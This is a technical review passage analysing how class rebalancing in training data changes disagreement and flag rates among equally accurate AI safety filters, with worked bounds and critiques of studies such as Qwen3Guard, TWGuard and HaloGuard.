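Average disagreement may also understate disagreement on the rare class. Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, measured obscurity separately for each class in nine credit data sets, without balancing. It was 0.138 for the rare class and 0.062 for the common class, so the models contradicted the reference more than twice as often on rare examples. If the same holds for safety filters, an average over all traffic would mostly reflect harmless messages and understate disagreement about harmful ones.

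Cavus then recalibrated each model's scores. With Platt scaling, obscurity fell to 0.021 for the common class and 0.084 for the rare class, but in two small data sets recalibration worsened calibration and increased disagreement. Platt scaling doesn't change how a model ranks inputs, so the improvement must come from changes in which scores pass the threshold of one half. Some of the new agreement may be of little value, because accurate probabilities for a rare outcome seldom exceed one half, and models that flag almost no cases rarely disagree.

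## Is the extra disagreement real or a side effect of a shifted threshold?

Two filters that flag almost nothing can disagree on only a few messages. Balancing makes filters flag more because it raises the scores of doubtful messages and developers often leave the threshold at one half. Some of the extra disagreement that Cavus and Biecek measured after balancing may therefore come from heavier flagging, even if the models rank inputs as consistently as before. No published experiment appears to separate the effect of heavier flagging from that of less consistent ranking, but simple counting shows how large the flagging effect could be.

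### Two ceilings on disagreement

Suppose filters $f$ and $g$ label the same $n$ messages as harmful or acceptable. Let $E_f$ and $E_g$ be the sets of messages they label wrongly, $F_f$ and $F_g$ the sets they flag as harmful, and $D$ the set on which they disagree.

Two filters disagree on a message exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right, so $D$ consists of the messages that belong to one error set but not the other:

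$$|D|=|E_f|+|E_g|-2\,|E_f\cap E_g|\;\le\;|E_f|+|E_g|$$

The same argument works for flags, because exactly one filter flags a message whenever the two disagree:

$$|D|=|F_f|+|F_g|-2\,|F_f\cap F_g|\;\le\;|F_f|+|F_g|$$

Dividing by $n$ shows that the disagreement rate cannot exceed either the sum of the filters' error rates or the sum of their flag rates.

A developer can calculate the flag ceiling on live traffic because it needs no labels. The error ceiling needs labels but is usually lower. A filter's flags are its false alarms plus the harmful messages it catches, and its errors are its false alarms plus the harmful messages it misses, so the error ceiling is lower if both filters catch more than half of the harmful messages. For the earlier filters P and Q, with 1,000 flags and 700 errors each, the flag ceiling is 2,000 messages and the error ceiling is 1,400.

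Two filters must also disagree on at least as many messages as the difference between their flag counts. If one filter flags 1,000 messages and the other 250, they must disagree on at least 750, even if they rank every message in the same order.

### When both filters flag more

If two filters each flag 400 of 100,000 messages, they can disagree on at most 800 messages, or 0.8%. If balancing raises each filter's count to 4,000 flags, they can disagree on up to 8,000 messages, or 8%.

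To reach 8,000, the filters would have to share no flags at all, which is unlikely if both work. If 500 of the messages are harmful and each filter catches at least 400 of them, the filters must share at least 300 flags, and the maximum falls to 7,400. A more realistic case is one in which the filters share three quarters of their flags both before and after balancing:

| | Before balancing | After balancing |
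|---|---|---|
| Flags per filter | 400 | 4,000 |
| Flags in common | 300 | 3,000 |
| Messages on which the filters disagree | 200 | 2,000 |
| Disagreement rate | 0.2% | 2% |
| Share of flagged messages that both filters flag | 60% | 60% |

The disagreement rate rises tenfold even though the overlap between the filters' flags stays the same. Researchers who reported only the disagreement rate would conclude that balancing had made the filters much less consistent.

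Heavier flagging can have this effect because it moves the decision boundary to a region with more examples. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work showing that good models' predictions vary most near the boundary. Cavus found the same pattern in credit data. Models almost never contradicted the best model where their average confidence in their labels was above 0.90, but 50% to 80% of them did near the 0.5 threshold.

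When harm is rare, few messages have a true chance of harm near 50%, but many have a chance near 1%. Fully balancing data in which 1% of messages are harmful multiplies the estimated odds of harm by 99, so a threshold of 50% then corresponds to a true chance of 1%. Suppose 100 messages have a true chance between 40% and 60%, and 3,000 have one between 0.67% and 1.5%, the range that balancing shifts to 40% to 60%. If two filters disagree on a fifth of the messages in the range around the threshold, they disagree on 20 such messages before balancing and 600 after it, even though their estimates are no noisier.

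### When balancing shifts filters unequally

Balancing may also shift some filters' scores more than others'. A model's type, settings and training length can all affect how much of the theoretical shift appears in its scores.

Suppose two filters rank all messages identically and give accurate probabilities before balancing. Both then flag a message when its chance of harm is at least 50%, so they agree on everything. Balancing multiplies the first filter's odds by the full factor of 99 but the second's by only 10. With the threshold still at 50%, the first filter now flags messages whose true chance of harm is at least 1%, and the second flags messages whose true chance is at least 9.1%. They disagree on every message in between, although they still rank all messages in the same order.

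There is some evidence of such shifts on the tabular datasets that Cavus and Biecek used. Stando, Cavus and Biecek (2024), in *The Effect of Balancing Methods on Model Behavior in Imbalanced Classification Problems*, assembled that collection and found that balancing significantly changed how models behaved and could bias them towards a balanced distribution. This finding is consistent with the odds shift, but it doesn't show how much the shift varied between models in the same Rashomon set.

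### What the reported figures imply

The high discrepancies in the tabular experiments already showed that some of the models were often wrong. If the tolerance of 0.05 applied to plain error rates, the reference model must have been inaccurate too. Write $e$ for its error rate. No competitor in the set has an error rate above $e+0.05$, so a discrepancy of 0.6 requires

$$e+(e+0.05)\ge 0.6,\quad\text{or}\quad e\ge 0.275$$

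The reference model, which is supposed to be the best available, would have to be wrong on at least 27.5% of inputs. On 16 of the 21 data sets, the rare class makes up less than 27.5% of the examples, so a model that always predicted the common class would be more accurate than the reference.

The median discrepancy after balancing with ANSMOTE was about 0.6. If that is the median over the 21 data sets, at least 11 had a discrepancy that high. Only five data sets have a rare class large enough for a reference error of 27.5% to beat always guessing the common class, so on at least six others the best model would have been less accurate than that guess.

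The unbalanced data pose the same problem. Their median discrepancy of about 0.4 requires a reference error of at least 17.5%. The rare class makes up more than 17.5% of the data in only seven data sets, so on at least four data sets the best model trained on the original data would have been less accurate than always guessing the common class. This is much harder to explain than poor accuracy after balancing, which deliberately accepts more false alarms to reduce misses. These models were trained on the original proportions and selected for accuracy. Either the reported medians are unreliable or Cavus and Biecek did not match their models on plain accuracy.

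By the flag ceiling, if two models disagree on 60% of inputs, at least one of them flags 30% or more. Only 2.3% of cases in the mammography data belong to the rare class, so fewer than 8% of that model's flags could be correct. A discrepancy of 0.6 on such data would have to come mostly from false alarms.

Cavus, Woźnica and Biecek (2025) found a similar figure in *The Role of Hyperparameters in Predictive Multiplicity*, without applying any performance tolerance. They trained six types of model on 21 data sets, varied the settings, and recorded the largest disagreement with a model that used the default settings. It averaged 0.615 for XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, 0.210 for random forests and 0.139 for decision trees. The balancing studies used a tool called forester, which can train XGBoost models. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it raises the possibility that the tolerance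 in those studies excluded few of the models that disagreed most.

### Which measure made the models "equal"?

Cavus and Biecek don't state which performance measure their tolerance of 0.05 applied to. AUC seems the most likely, because both balancing studies report performance gains in AUC. In his later study of credit data, Cavus also kept every model whose AUC was within 5% of the best, then counted disagreements at a threshold of 0.5. But that study used a different tool. The balancing studies used *forester*, which ranks models by accuracy unless the user selects another measure, such as AUC, F1 or balanced accuracy (Ruczyński and Kozak, 2024). Matching on AUC is therefore an inference, which readers should be able to check in the public code for the two balancing studies.

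The models may instead have had similar accuracy on balanced data. By default, forester splits the data it receives into 60% for training, 20% for testing and 20% for validation. If Cavus and Biecek gave it the balanced training data and used its scores to select models, they would have measured accuracy on data with classes of equal size.

On such data, the error rate is the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate. A reference model with a balanced error of 12.5% could therefore have a false alarm rate of up to 25%, and a competitor with a balanced error of 17.5% could have one of up to 35%. At those maximum rates, if their false alarms didn't overlap, the two models would disagree on 60% of common-class inputs, which make up nearly all of a strongly imbalanced test set. A discrepancy close to 0.6 would need a reference error of only about 12.5%, which is far more plausible than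 27.5%.

Under either explanation, the models may not have been equally accurate on the unbalanced test data at the threshold where Cavus and Biecek counted disagreements. At least some of the measured increase probably reflects differences in how readily models flagged inputs. The published figures don't show how much, because they don't include each model's flag rate or recall.

### Accuracy is too loose and AUC ignores the threshold

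Matching filters on plain accuracy would not have solved the problem, because a loose tolerance admits useless filters when harm is rare. At 1% prevalence, a filter that flags nothing has an error rate of 1%, so a tolerance of 0.05 admits it even if the reference filter is perfect.

The same happens at any prevalence up to 5%, which covers four of the 21 data sets in the December study. Banerjee and colleagues (2026) use a definition of the Rashomon set with the same additive form, but they treat the tolerance as a choice for each application. For rare harm, the tolerance would have to be much smaller than the prevalence.

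Selecting filters by AUC excludes the filter that flags nothing if it gives every message the same score, because its AUC is then only 0.5. But AUC does not depend on the threshold, so both filters in the earlier example of unequal shifts still qualify. A tolerance of 0.05 in AUC also allows large differences between filters. With 500 harmful messages among 100,000, a filter with an AUC of 0.95 ranks an average of 4,975 acceptable messages above each harmful one, compared with 9,950 at an AUC of 0.90. On four of the nine data sets in the credit study by Cavus, every model that the automated search produced met the AUC tolerance.

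F1 depends on the threshold, and Cavus and colleagues used it in their study of model settings because their classes were imbalanced. They found that models with the same F1 could behave quite differently. One reason is that models with the same F1 can flag different shares of messages. Suppose one filter catches 400 of 500 harmful messages with 600 false alarms, and another catches 200 with 50 false alarms. Both have an F1 of 0.533, but the first flags 1,000 messages and the second flags 250, so they must disagree on at least 750.

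### When more overlap means less disagreement

The form of the performance limit matters as well as the measure. In a theorem by Ganesh and colleagues, a fixed limit reverses the usual link between overlap and disagreement.

Their theorem compares two training sets of the same size that differ in one example. A model qualifies if its training error is no higher than a fixed limit, which is the same for both sets. To measure how hard the classes are to separate, Ganesh and colleagues use the overlapping coefficient

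$$\text{OVL}=\int \min\bigl(P_0(x),P_1(x)\bigr)\,dx$$

where $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the distributions of inputs in the two classes. It is 0 if the classes never overlap and 1 if they have identical distributions.

The theorem assumes that one of the two differing examples is at least as hard as the other for every model that qualifies on either training set, and it makes a similar assumption about the best possible model for each set. The proof also requires the two classes to be equally common. Under these conditions, the training set with the harder example has at least as much overlap, and every model that qualifies on it also qualifies on the other set.

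The central step of the proof is a subtraction. Because the two training sets share all their other examples, a model's errors on those examples cancel out:

$$L_1(f)-L_2(f)=\frac{1}{n}\bigl(\ell_1(f)-\ell_2(f)\bigr)\ge 0$$

Here $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the model's error rates on the harder and easier training sets, and $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, each 0 or 1, are its errors on the examples that differ between the sets. A model that stays within the error limit on the harder set therefore also stays within it on the easier one.

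For example, take two training sets of 1,000 messages that share 999 messages. The last message is a question about the weather in the first set and a joke about killing a houseplant in the second. A filter belongs to the Rashomon set if it makes at most 50 errors. Suppose a filter makes 50 errors on the shared messages, handles the question correctly and wrongly flags the joke. It makes 50 errors on the first set and 51 on the second, so replacing the question with the joke removes it from the Rashomon set. Removing a filter can lower ambiguity but never raise it.

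Another step connects this result to the overlap between classes. When the classes are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is half the overlapping coefficient, so a harder data set has more overlap. The published proof treats the best models for the two training sets as making the same errors on the shared examples, but two different models may not. The argument still works if the first assumption also covers the best model for the harder set. That model's error rate is then no higher on the easier set than on the harder one, and the best model for the easier set does at least as well there. The result about which models qualify doesn't depend on this step.

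Earlier studies found that harder tasks produce more disagreement. The theorem doesn't contradict them, because they compared different tasks and let the limit depend on the task. Ganesh and colleagues argue that data preparation shouldn't change the standard for a good model, so the limit should stay the same when a developer compares versions of one data set.

### Tests with active learning

The theorem covers one changed example, and its proof extends to several if the harder-example condition holds for every changed pair. Ganesh and colleagues offer only a conjecture for the general case. They tested it with active learning, which selects the unlabelled examples most worth labelling.

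They started with 500, 1,000 or 2,000 labelled examples and added 100 at a time for five steps. They compared five ways of choosing the new examples. One chose at random, another chose those on which a model was least confident, and a third chose those on which 100 models disagreed most. The other two methods, which were new, chose examples on which every model had low confidence (MultLow) or every model had high confidence (MultHigh).

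The researchers trained 100 models on each resulting data set. They used the same limit for every method, set as low as possible while still letting at least 50 models from each method qualify. They then measured ambiguity on a common test set and calculated its rank correlation with overlap. The table shows average correlations over ten repetitions on US census income data.

| Model type | 2,000 starting examples, one step | 500 starting examples, five steps |
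|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −0.80 | −0.57 |
| Small neural network | −0.85 | −0.25 |
| Random forest | −0.41 | −0.02 |

The negative correlations support the conjecture, since data with more overlap tended to produce less disagreement. MultLow was consistently among the methods with the lowest ambiguity and MultHigh among those with the highest, at similar accuracy. This fits the earlier argument for keeping disputed messages in the training data, because hard examples rule out filters that easy ones do not.

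The relationship weakened when the data sets differed more. At most about 5% of the examples could differ between two data sets after one step from 2,000 examples, but up to half could differ after five steps from 500. For random forests, the correlation almost vanished in the second setting. It was unreliable even in the more favourable setting, where its standard deviation across repetitions was 0.40, about as large as its average. The random forest result gives the least support for applying the theory to the balancing studies, which also used tree-based models.

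### Why the theorem doesn't cover resampling

Random resampling changes how common each class is but, on average, does not change the distribution within each class. The overlapping coefficient therefore stays about the same, while the lowest achievable error can change a great deal.

Suppose the overlap between harmful and harmless messages is 0.2. After full balancing, the lowest achievable error is half of that, or 10%. In the original data, where 1% of messages are harmful, the lowest achievable error is at most 1%, because a filter that flags nothing is wrong only on the harmful messages. If the error limit is 5% for both datasets, the filter that flags nothing would qualify on the original data, but no filter would qualify on the balanced data unless it had memorised some of the examples. Overlap can't explain this difference, because it is the same in both datasets.

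Resampling also alters too many examples to count as a small change to the data. If 1,000 of 100,000 messages are harmful, balancing the classes produces 198,000 examples by oversampling or 2,000 by undersampling, so the training sets differ in size. A developer could keep the size at 100,000 by using 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless examples, but at least 49,000 examples would still differ from the original data.

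The harder-example condition fails too. Every change replaces a harmless message with a harmful one, and which message is harder depends on the filter. A filter that flags too readily tends to get the harmful message right and the harmless one wrong, while a filter that flags too rarely tends to do the reverse. If both kinds of filter qualify, neither message is harder for all of the qualifying filters.

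The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect resampling to raise or lower disagreement. It does show that the choice of performance standard can determine whether a result shows a rise or a fall. A fair comparison should hold the original and balanced filters to the same standard, measured on the same data with the original class proportions.

### Comparisons that would isolate a real effect

The most direct test is to compare filters at an equal flag rate. The developer gives each filter its own threshold so that every filter flags, say, 400 of 100,000 messages. Two filters can then disagree on at most 800 messages (the flag ceiling), both before and after balancing, and differences in flag rate no longer force any disagreement. If balanced filters still disagree more, they must differ more in which messages they rank highest.

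In the earlier table, two filters disagreed on 200 messages before balancing and 2,000 after. Suppose the developer raises the balanced filters' thresholds until each flags 400 messages again. If they now disagree on 200, heavier flagging explains the whole increase. If they disagree on 400, balancing has doubled their disagreement at this flag rate, but that accounts for only 200 of the 1,800 extra disagreements. The answer may differ at other flag rates, so the comparison is worth repeating at 4,000 flags by lowering the original filters' thresholds.

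This comparison needs no labels and suits a platform whose human reviewers can check only a fixed number of messages. Its main practical problem is tied scores. A decision tree gives every message in the same leaf the same score, so a small change in the threshold may add hundreds of flags at once.

Equal recall is a better standard if the platform must catch a certain share of harmful messages. For example, each filter's threshold might be set to catch 400 of 500 harmful messages. A filter that ranks messages poorly will need more flags to reach that target, so flag rates can still differ, and the extra false alarms will count as disagreement. That is reasonable, because a platform using that filter would have to deal with them. But recall is hard to match precisely when harm is rare. With 500 harmful messages, a measured recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points,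 so some disagreement will come from chance differences in where the thresholds end up.

A third option is to correct the scores and then apply the same threshold to every filter. This tests the system a careful developer would deploy, in which the threshold reflects how harmful misses are relative to false alarms. After random resampling, the developer can reverse the odds shift with the known multiplier, but this doesn't remove errors that a model makes for other reasons. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) reports that decision trees trained on imbalanced data overestimated the average probability of the rare class by as much as 23.4%. The trees showed a clear bias unless the classes were nearly equal in size. Such an error is small compared with a factor of 99, but if it differs between models, it can still create disagreement near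 the threshold.

The developer can instead learn the correction from held-out data. In the credit study by Cavus, which didn't involve balancing, Platt scaling and beta calibration both reduced disagreement. Beta calibration, which fits a more flexible curve, lowered obscurity by about 71% for the common class and 33% for the rare class. Recalibrated models may agree more simply because they flag fewer cases, so it would help to report flag rates alongside corrected scores.

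Learned corrections also need enough data. The two data sets on which recalibration increased disagreement had only 200 and 264 held-out cases. When harm is rare, the number of harmful examples matters most. At a prevalence of 0.5%, a held-out set of 10,000 messages contains only about 50 harmful ones.

If the extra disagreement disappears in these comparisons, it still affected users while the balanced filters ran at a threshold of one half, because the company's choice of filter determined whether it blocked their messages. In that case, the developer could fix the problem by changing the threshold, without giving up balanced training data.

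## What happens when current safety classifiers are trained on rebalanced data?

Alibaba's Qwen team made its safety classifier more permissive by training it on a larger share of safe examples. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares training on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples with training on twice the proportion of safe ones. The second filter labeled some borderline test items safe that the first had labeled unsafe. The report doesn't give the number of items.

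The odds shift predicts this direction. Doubling the number of safe examples per unsafe example, from one to two, halves the estimated odds of harm. A message that the balanced filter scores at 60% has odds of 1.5, which fall to 0.75, or a score of 43%. With the threshold still at one half, the new filter should pass every message that the balanced filter scored between 50% and 67%. Messages outside that range should keep their labels.

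### Turning conflicts into a third label

The Qwen team used this effect to find borderline items. Its filter has three labels (safe, controversial and unsafe), but its training data contained few controversial examples. The team created more in four steps:

1. Divide the training data into two halves, Part A and Part B.
2. Train two models on Part A, one with a larger share of safe examples and the other with a larger share of unsafe ones.
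3. Apply both models to Part B. If they agree on an item, keep the label they share. If they conflict, label the item controversial.
4. Swap the halves and repeat, so that models trained on Part B label Part A.

Having a model label only the half of the data it wasn't trained on reduces the risk that it repeats memorised labels. The team then split the data again and used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to correct remaining labelling errors.

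The report contradicts itself about which ratio produces which model. It describes the model trained with extra safe examples as "strict", meaning that it tends to predict "unsafe", and the one trained with extra unsafe examples as "loose". But the team's preliminary finding was that extra safe examples make a model more permissive. The two descriptions were probably swapped. The procedure works either way, because it only requires one model of each kind.

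A more serious gap is the lack of a baseline comparing two models trained at the same ratio and differing only in random seed. Without one, readers cannot tell how many "controversial" labels result from the change in ratio and how many from ordinary variation between training runs.

### Equal averages, different labels

Users can run the finished filter in strict mode, which treats controversial items as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats them as safe. The table shows F1 scores for the largest version (8 billion parameters) on seven sets of English prompts.

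| Test set | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The two modes perform almost equally well on average, but they give opposite labels to every item the model considers controversial. The Qwen team reports a higher average of 90.0 by taking the better mode for each test set. A company could match that average only if it already knew which mode suited its own policy.

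The report doesn't state how many items are controversial, but the F1 scores set a minimum. Write $H$ for the number of harmful prompts, $F$ for the number of flags and $C$ for the number of correct flags. Then

$$F_1=\frac{2C}{F+H},\quad\text{so}\quad F=\frac{2C}{F_1}-H$$

Strict mode flags everything that loose mode flags, plus the controversial items, so it has at least as many correct flags. On ToxicChat, the number of extra flags is therefore at least

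$$2C_{\text{loose}}\left(\frac{1}{0.689}-\frac{1}{0.828}\right)\approx 0.49\,C_{\text{loose}}$$

An F1 of 0.828 also requires loose mode to catch at least 71% of the harmful prompts, so there must be at least 34% as many controversial prompts as harmful ones. When harm is rare, controversial prompts can be a small share of all traffic but a large share of the prompts a filter might block.

The team also trained a 4-billion-parameter version without the third label. On ToxicChat it scored 71.1, between strict mode's 66.2 and loose mode's 80.9 at the same stage of development. On Aegis it scored 86.1, between strict mode's 90.9 and loose mode's 75.3. A filter with only two labels can apply only one compromise between strict and loose, and the class ratio of its training data helps determine where that compromise falls.

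### Natural and balanced training in Taiwan

Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) compare class ratios more explicitly in *TWGuard*. The researchers, from the Taiwanese company Chunghwa Telecom, fine-tuned Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 to recognise harmful prompts in the language used in Taiwan. They trained one version on data with 7.18% unsafe examples, which they describe as the natural rate, and two versions on balanced data, one of them without synthetic examples.

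All three versions classified the same 665 test prompts, of which 133 were unsafe. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Training data | Examples | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.18% unsafe | 16,267 | 0.992 | 0.940 | 0.002 | 0.965 | 8 | 1 |
| Balanced | 2,336 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.009 | 0.962 | 5 | 5 |
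| Balanced, no synthetic examples | 1,078 | 0.935 | 0.977 | 0.017 | 0.956 | 3 | 9 |

Balancing the data raised both recall and false alarms, as the odds shift predicts. The first two filters are about equally accurate, with 9 and 10 errors. But they disagree on at least 7 prompts, because one has 4 more false alarms and the other has 3 more misses. If they share no errors, they disagree on 19. The published figures don't show the exact number.

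The balanced filter raised five false alarms and the other filter raised one, which is a large ratio but involves very few prompts. Suppose the balanced filter repeated the other filter's one false alarm and added four of its own. If both filters were equally prone to false alarms, all four would still come from the same filter 12.5% of the time. Chu and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so a different seed might have changed the result.

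The comparison also changes both the class ratio and the amount of training data. The balanced version appears to keep all of the roughly 1,168 unsafe training examples and discard about 92% of the safe ones, leaving one seventh as much data. Its area under the precision-recall curve was slightly lower (0.950 against 0.970), which suggests that it ranked prompts slightly worse as well as flagging more of them. The loss of safe examples could explain this even if the class ratio had no effect. Oversampling the unsafe examples would have been a useful third condition, because it changes the ratio and keeps all the data.

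Even the "natural" rate of 7.18% depends partly on how the researchers assembled the data. Almost half of the unsafe examples are synthetic, and most of the rest come from a discussion forum. In the chatbot logs, annotators found only 48 unsafe prompts among 21,012 distinct ones, or about 0.2%. They checked only the 930 prompts that automated tools had selected, so the true rate may be higher, but it is probably still well below 7.18%.

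Small differences in false alarm rates matter much more when harmful messages are this rare. If the measured rates held for 100,000 messages with 500 harmful ones, the first filter would catch about 470 harmful messages with 187 false alarms, and the balanced one would catch 481 with 935. Their precision would be 72% and 34%, although their F1 scores on the test set differ by only 0.003. The test set is too small to make these estimates reliable, but they show that two filters can score almost the same on a test set with 20% harmful prompts and still perform very differently when harmful messages are rare.

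### Six ways to handle imbalance

The widest comparison of methods comes from Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. They wanted to detect harmful responses from chat models, and only 3.66% of their 41,944 pairs of prompts and responses were harmful. They fine-tuned five classifiers using six strategies:

- ordinary training on the original data
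- a weighted loss
- oversampling
- undersampling
- oversampling combined with weighting
- focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies confidently

Oversampling and undersampling raised the harmful share to 20% rather than 50%. This multiplied the odds that a training example is harmful by about 6.5, compared with about 26 for full balancing. It was also milder than any balancing in the tabular experiments, where rare examples made up at least 44% of the balanced data.

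For each classifier, the researchers chose the strategy with the highest recall on 5,236 validation pairs, using F1 to decide between strategies whose recall was within 0.02 of each other. The table shows the chosen strategies and their test results.

| Classifier | Winning strategy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | Ordinary training | 0.644 | 0.755 | 0.695 | 0.683 |
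| Prompt-Guard-2 | Oversampling | 0.613 | 0.751 | 0.675 | 0.646 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Weighted loss | 0.749 | 0.876 | 0.807 | 0.885 |
| WildGuard | Oversampling | 0.576 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.685 |
| LAYA | Focal loss | 0.603 | 0.715 | 0.654 | 0.706 |

No strategy won consistently, and undersampling never won. Mishra and colleagues state that plain fine-tuning doesn't work well with so few harmful examples, but it won for DeBERTa-v3. The paper gives no scores for the losing strategies, so the winning margins are unknown. Comparing the table's rows doesn't show which strategy is better either, because each row also uses a different classifier.

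Some strategies may have won by chance, because the validation data contain only about 190 harmful pairs. A difference of 0.02 in recall amounts to about four pairs. At a recall of 75%, the standard error is about three percentage points, which is larger than the margin for calling a tie. The selection rule may also favour strategies that just make a classifier flag more. The paper describes choosing a final threshold by F1 but doesn't make clear which threshold the researchers used to compare recall.

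The choice between the six strategies is therefore itself a source of arbitrary variation. Two teams with the same data and classifier could pick different strategies because of a handful of validation examples and end up with filters that block different responses. The experiment doesn't show how many responses this would affect.

### Relabelling doubtful examples

Developers of the newest safety classifiers usually combine class balancing with data filtering, relabelling and synthetic examples, which makes the effect of the class ratio harder to isolate.

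In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) started with 1,918,565 examples from public safety data sets. They asked the language model GLM-5.1 to relabel each one and kept those where it agreed with the original label. Where it disagreed, they ran it three more times. If all three runs supported changing the label, human experts either confirmed the change or removed the example. If the runs split two to one, the researchers relabelled the example "borderline".

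This process left 1,121,574 examples. The researchers then sampled from these to reach a target ratio. The final set had 811,897 examples, of which 55.43% were safe, 39.06% unsafe and 5.51% borderline.

The borderline class preserves some of the doubtful examples that ordinary cleaning would delete, but only those on which GLM-5.1 was uncertain. When the model confidently assigned a different label and the experts rejected it, the example was lost, even if the original label was right. Examples whose original label was right may be especially useful, because they correct a mistake that a language model makes consistently. The paper doesn't report how many of the nearly 800,000 examples lost at this stage were of this kind.

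Liu and colleagues also added written reasoning to some of DT-Guard's training examples, favoring borderline ones, although the model outputs only labels. Adding reasoning to every example lowered the average F1 from 0.856 to 0.828. Adding it to all borderline examples and half of the rest gave 0.860, compared with 0.840 when half of all examples had reasoning regardless of type. This is evidence that more detailed supervision is useful for borderline examples, though the gain over using no reasoning was only 0.004. The researchers didn't test the effect of deleting the borderline examples.

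A later training stage uses examples that the filter classifies inconsistently. The researchers ran the partly trained filter three times on each training example and selected those it classified correctly only once or twice. They then trained it to prefer its correct answers over its incorrect ones, which raised average F1 from 0.864 to 0.878. This might make the filter more consistent between runs, but they report only the improvement in F1.

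### Harmless examples that look harmful

Astroware AI generated the doubtful examples for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a prompt filter, instead of collecting them. The company wrote a policy with 2,940 subcategories and had language models produce training prompts for them. For each harmful subcategory, it also generated harmless prompts that used similar vocabulary for a legitimate purpose. A request for help with arson might have a counterpart about how investigators detect accelerants.

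Of the 1,259,451 prompts in the final data set, 35.0% are harmful, 47.9% are harmless but close to a policy boundary, and 17.2% are ordinary harmless prompts. The large share of harmless prompts near a boundary should rule out filters that rely on alarming words, so it could also make equally accurate filters agree more, but the company didn't test this.

Unlike DT-Guard's borderline examples, these boundary prompts are supposed to have a clear label under the policy, even though they resemble harmful prompts. The filter has no third label for unclear cases. A language model checks each prompt against the policy and rewrites those that don't fit. Prompts on which informed people would disagree may therefore be missing from the data, or have a confident label that reflects only this policy.

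A common error in resampling studies is to leave near-copies of test prompts in the training data. Astroware AI avoided this by keeping each prompt, its harmless counterpart, and all their variants and translations in the same data split.

The company also reviewed 1,420 of its filters' apparent errors and judged that the test labels were wrong in 51.5% of cases. The share was 77% for apparent misses but only 3% for apparent false alarms. Correcting these labels raised the smaller filter's F1 from 0.909 to 0.953. The estimate probably favours the filter, because the company applied its own policy and reviewed only cases where the filter and the test disagreed. Even so, errors in test labels may shift scores by much more than the point or less that separates many filters, which makes it harder to establish that two filters are equally accurate.

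### Balance within each language

The overall class ratio can hide a severe imbalance within part of the data. In an early design, Astroware AI translated only the harmful prompts into other languages. The filter learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it flagged the Chinese translation of "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The company then translated harmless prompts too. In one uncontrolled build, translated safe prompts grew to 65.6% of the data, and the filter caught fewer harmful English prompts. Both errors fit the odds shift, which applies to one script in the first case and to the whole data set in the second.

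The smaller filter still wrongly flags about two thirds of safe prompts in Indic and Southeast Asian languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes this partly to these groups having the smallest shares of harmful training examples, but its own figures contradict that.

| Language group | Harmful share of training data | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% |
| European and Semitic | 26.7% | 16.2% |
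| Arabic script | 27.7% | 22.9% |
| Indic | 28.7% | 68.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 62.7% |

The three groups with much lower false positive rates have even smaller harmful shares. A shortage of harmful examples should make a filter flag less, not more. The class ratio can't explain the jump in the opposite direction either, because going from 27.7% to 28.7% multiplies the odds by only 1.05. Poorer translations or the underlying model's weaker knowledge of these languages seem more likely causes. Adding harmful examples in response could make the false alarms worse.

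### Filters that compare messages with stored examples

Some filters don't learn a decision rule by fine-tuning. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HoloAegis*, use a fixed network to convert each message to an embedding. They group the embeddings of safe training examples into up to 300 clusters, do the same for unsafe ones, and store the centres. To score a new message $q$, they calculate its distance from the nearest centres in each set $A$:

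$$U(q;A)=-\tau\log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{a\in N_k(q,A)}e^{(q\cdot a-1)/\tau}\right)$$

Here $N_k(q,A)$ contains the $k$ nearest centres, usually ten, and $\tau$ controls how much more weight the closest ones get. The score compares the distances to the unsafe and safe centres. Because the formula averages over the same number of centres for each class, adding more safe examples doesn't automatically make "safe" more likely. The odds shift should therefore have little effect.

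The researchers varied the share of toxic examples in the training data but left the test data unchanged. They also tested a simpler method that compares messages directly with individual toxic examples. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC) and the false positive rate when each method catches 90% of toxic messages.

| Toxic share of training data | HoloAegis: AUC | HoloAegis: false positives | Simpler method: AUC | Simpler method: false positives |
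|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.931 | 21.0% | 0.843 | 56.0% |
| 5% | 0.952 | 10.9% | 0.888 | 42.9% |
| 7.5% (original) | 0.955 | 10.8% | 0.904 | 34.7% |
| 20% | 0.955 | 10.8% | 0.904 | 34.7% |

Holding recall at 90% removes the effect of a shifted threshold, so the extra false alarms when toxic examples make up 1% of the training data mean that the filter is worse at ranking toxic messages above safe ones. This is probably because it has fewer toxic examples to learn from. If the researchers kept all the safe examples, they had to discard about seven eighths of the toxic ones to reach 1%. The result is therefore more relevant to collecting new harmful examples than to duplicating existing ones.

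The 20% row provides little evidence about balancing. Both methods have exactly the same results there as on the original data, which suggests that the intended change never took effect. Li and colleagues don't comment on the match.

They come close to measuring consistency in another experiment, where they drew 12 to 20 random resamples of the stored examples and measured how much each message's score varied. Storing cluster centres instead of every example cut the variance by a factor of roughly 2 to 14, depending on the number of examples and centres. But labels could still flip just as often if clustering also pulls scores closer to the threshold. The researchers didn't count label changes or vary the class ratio in this experiment.

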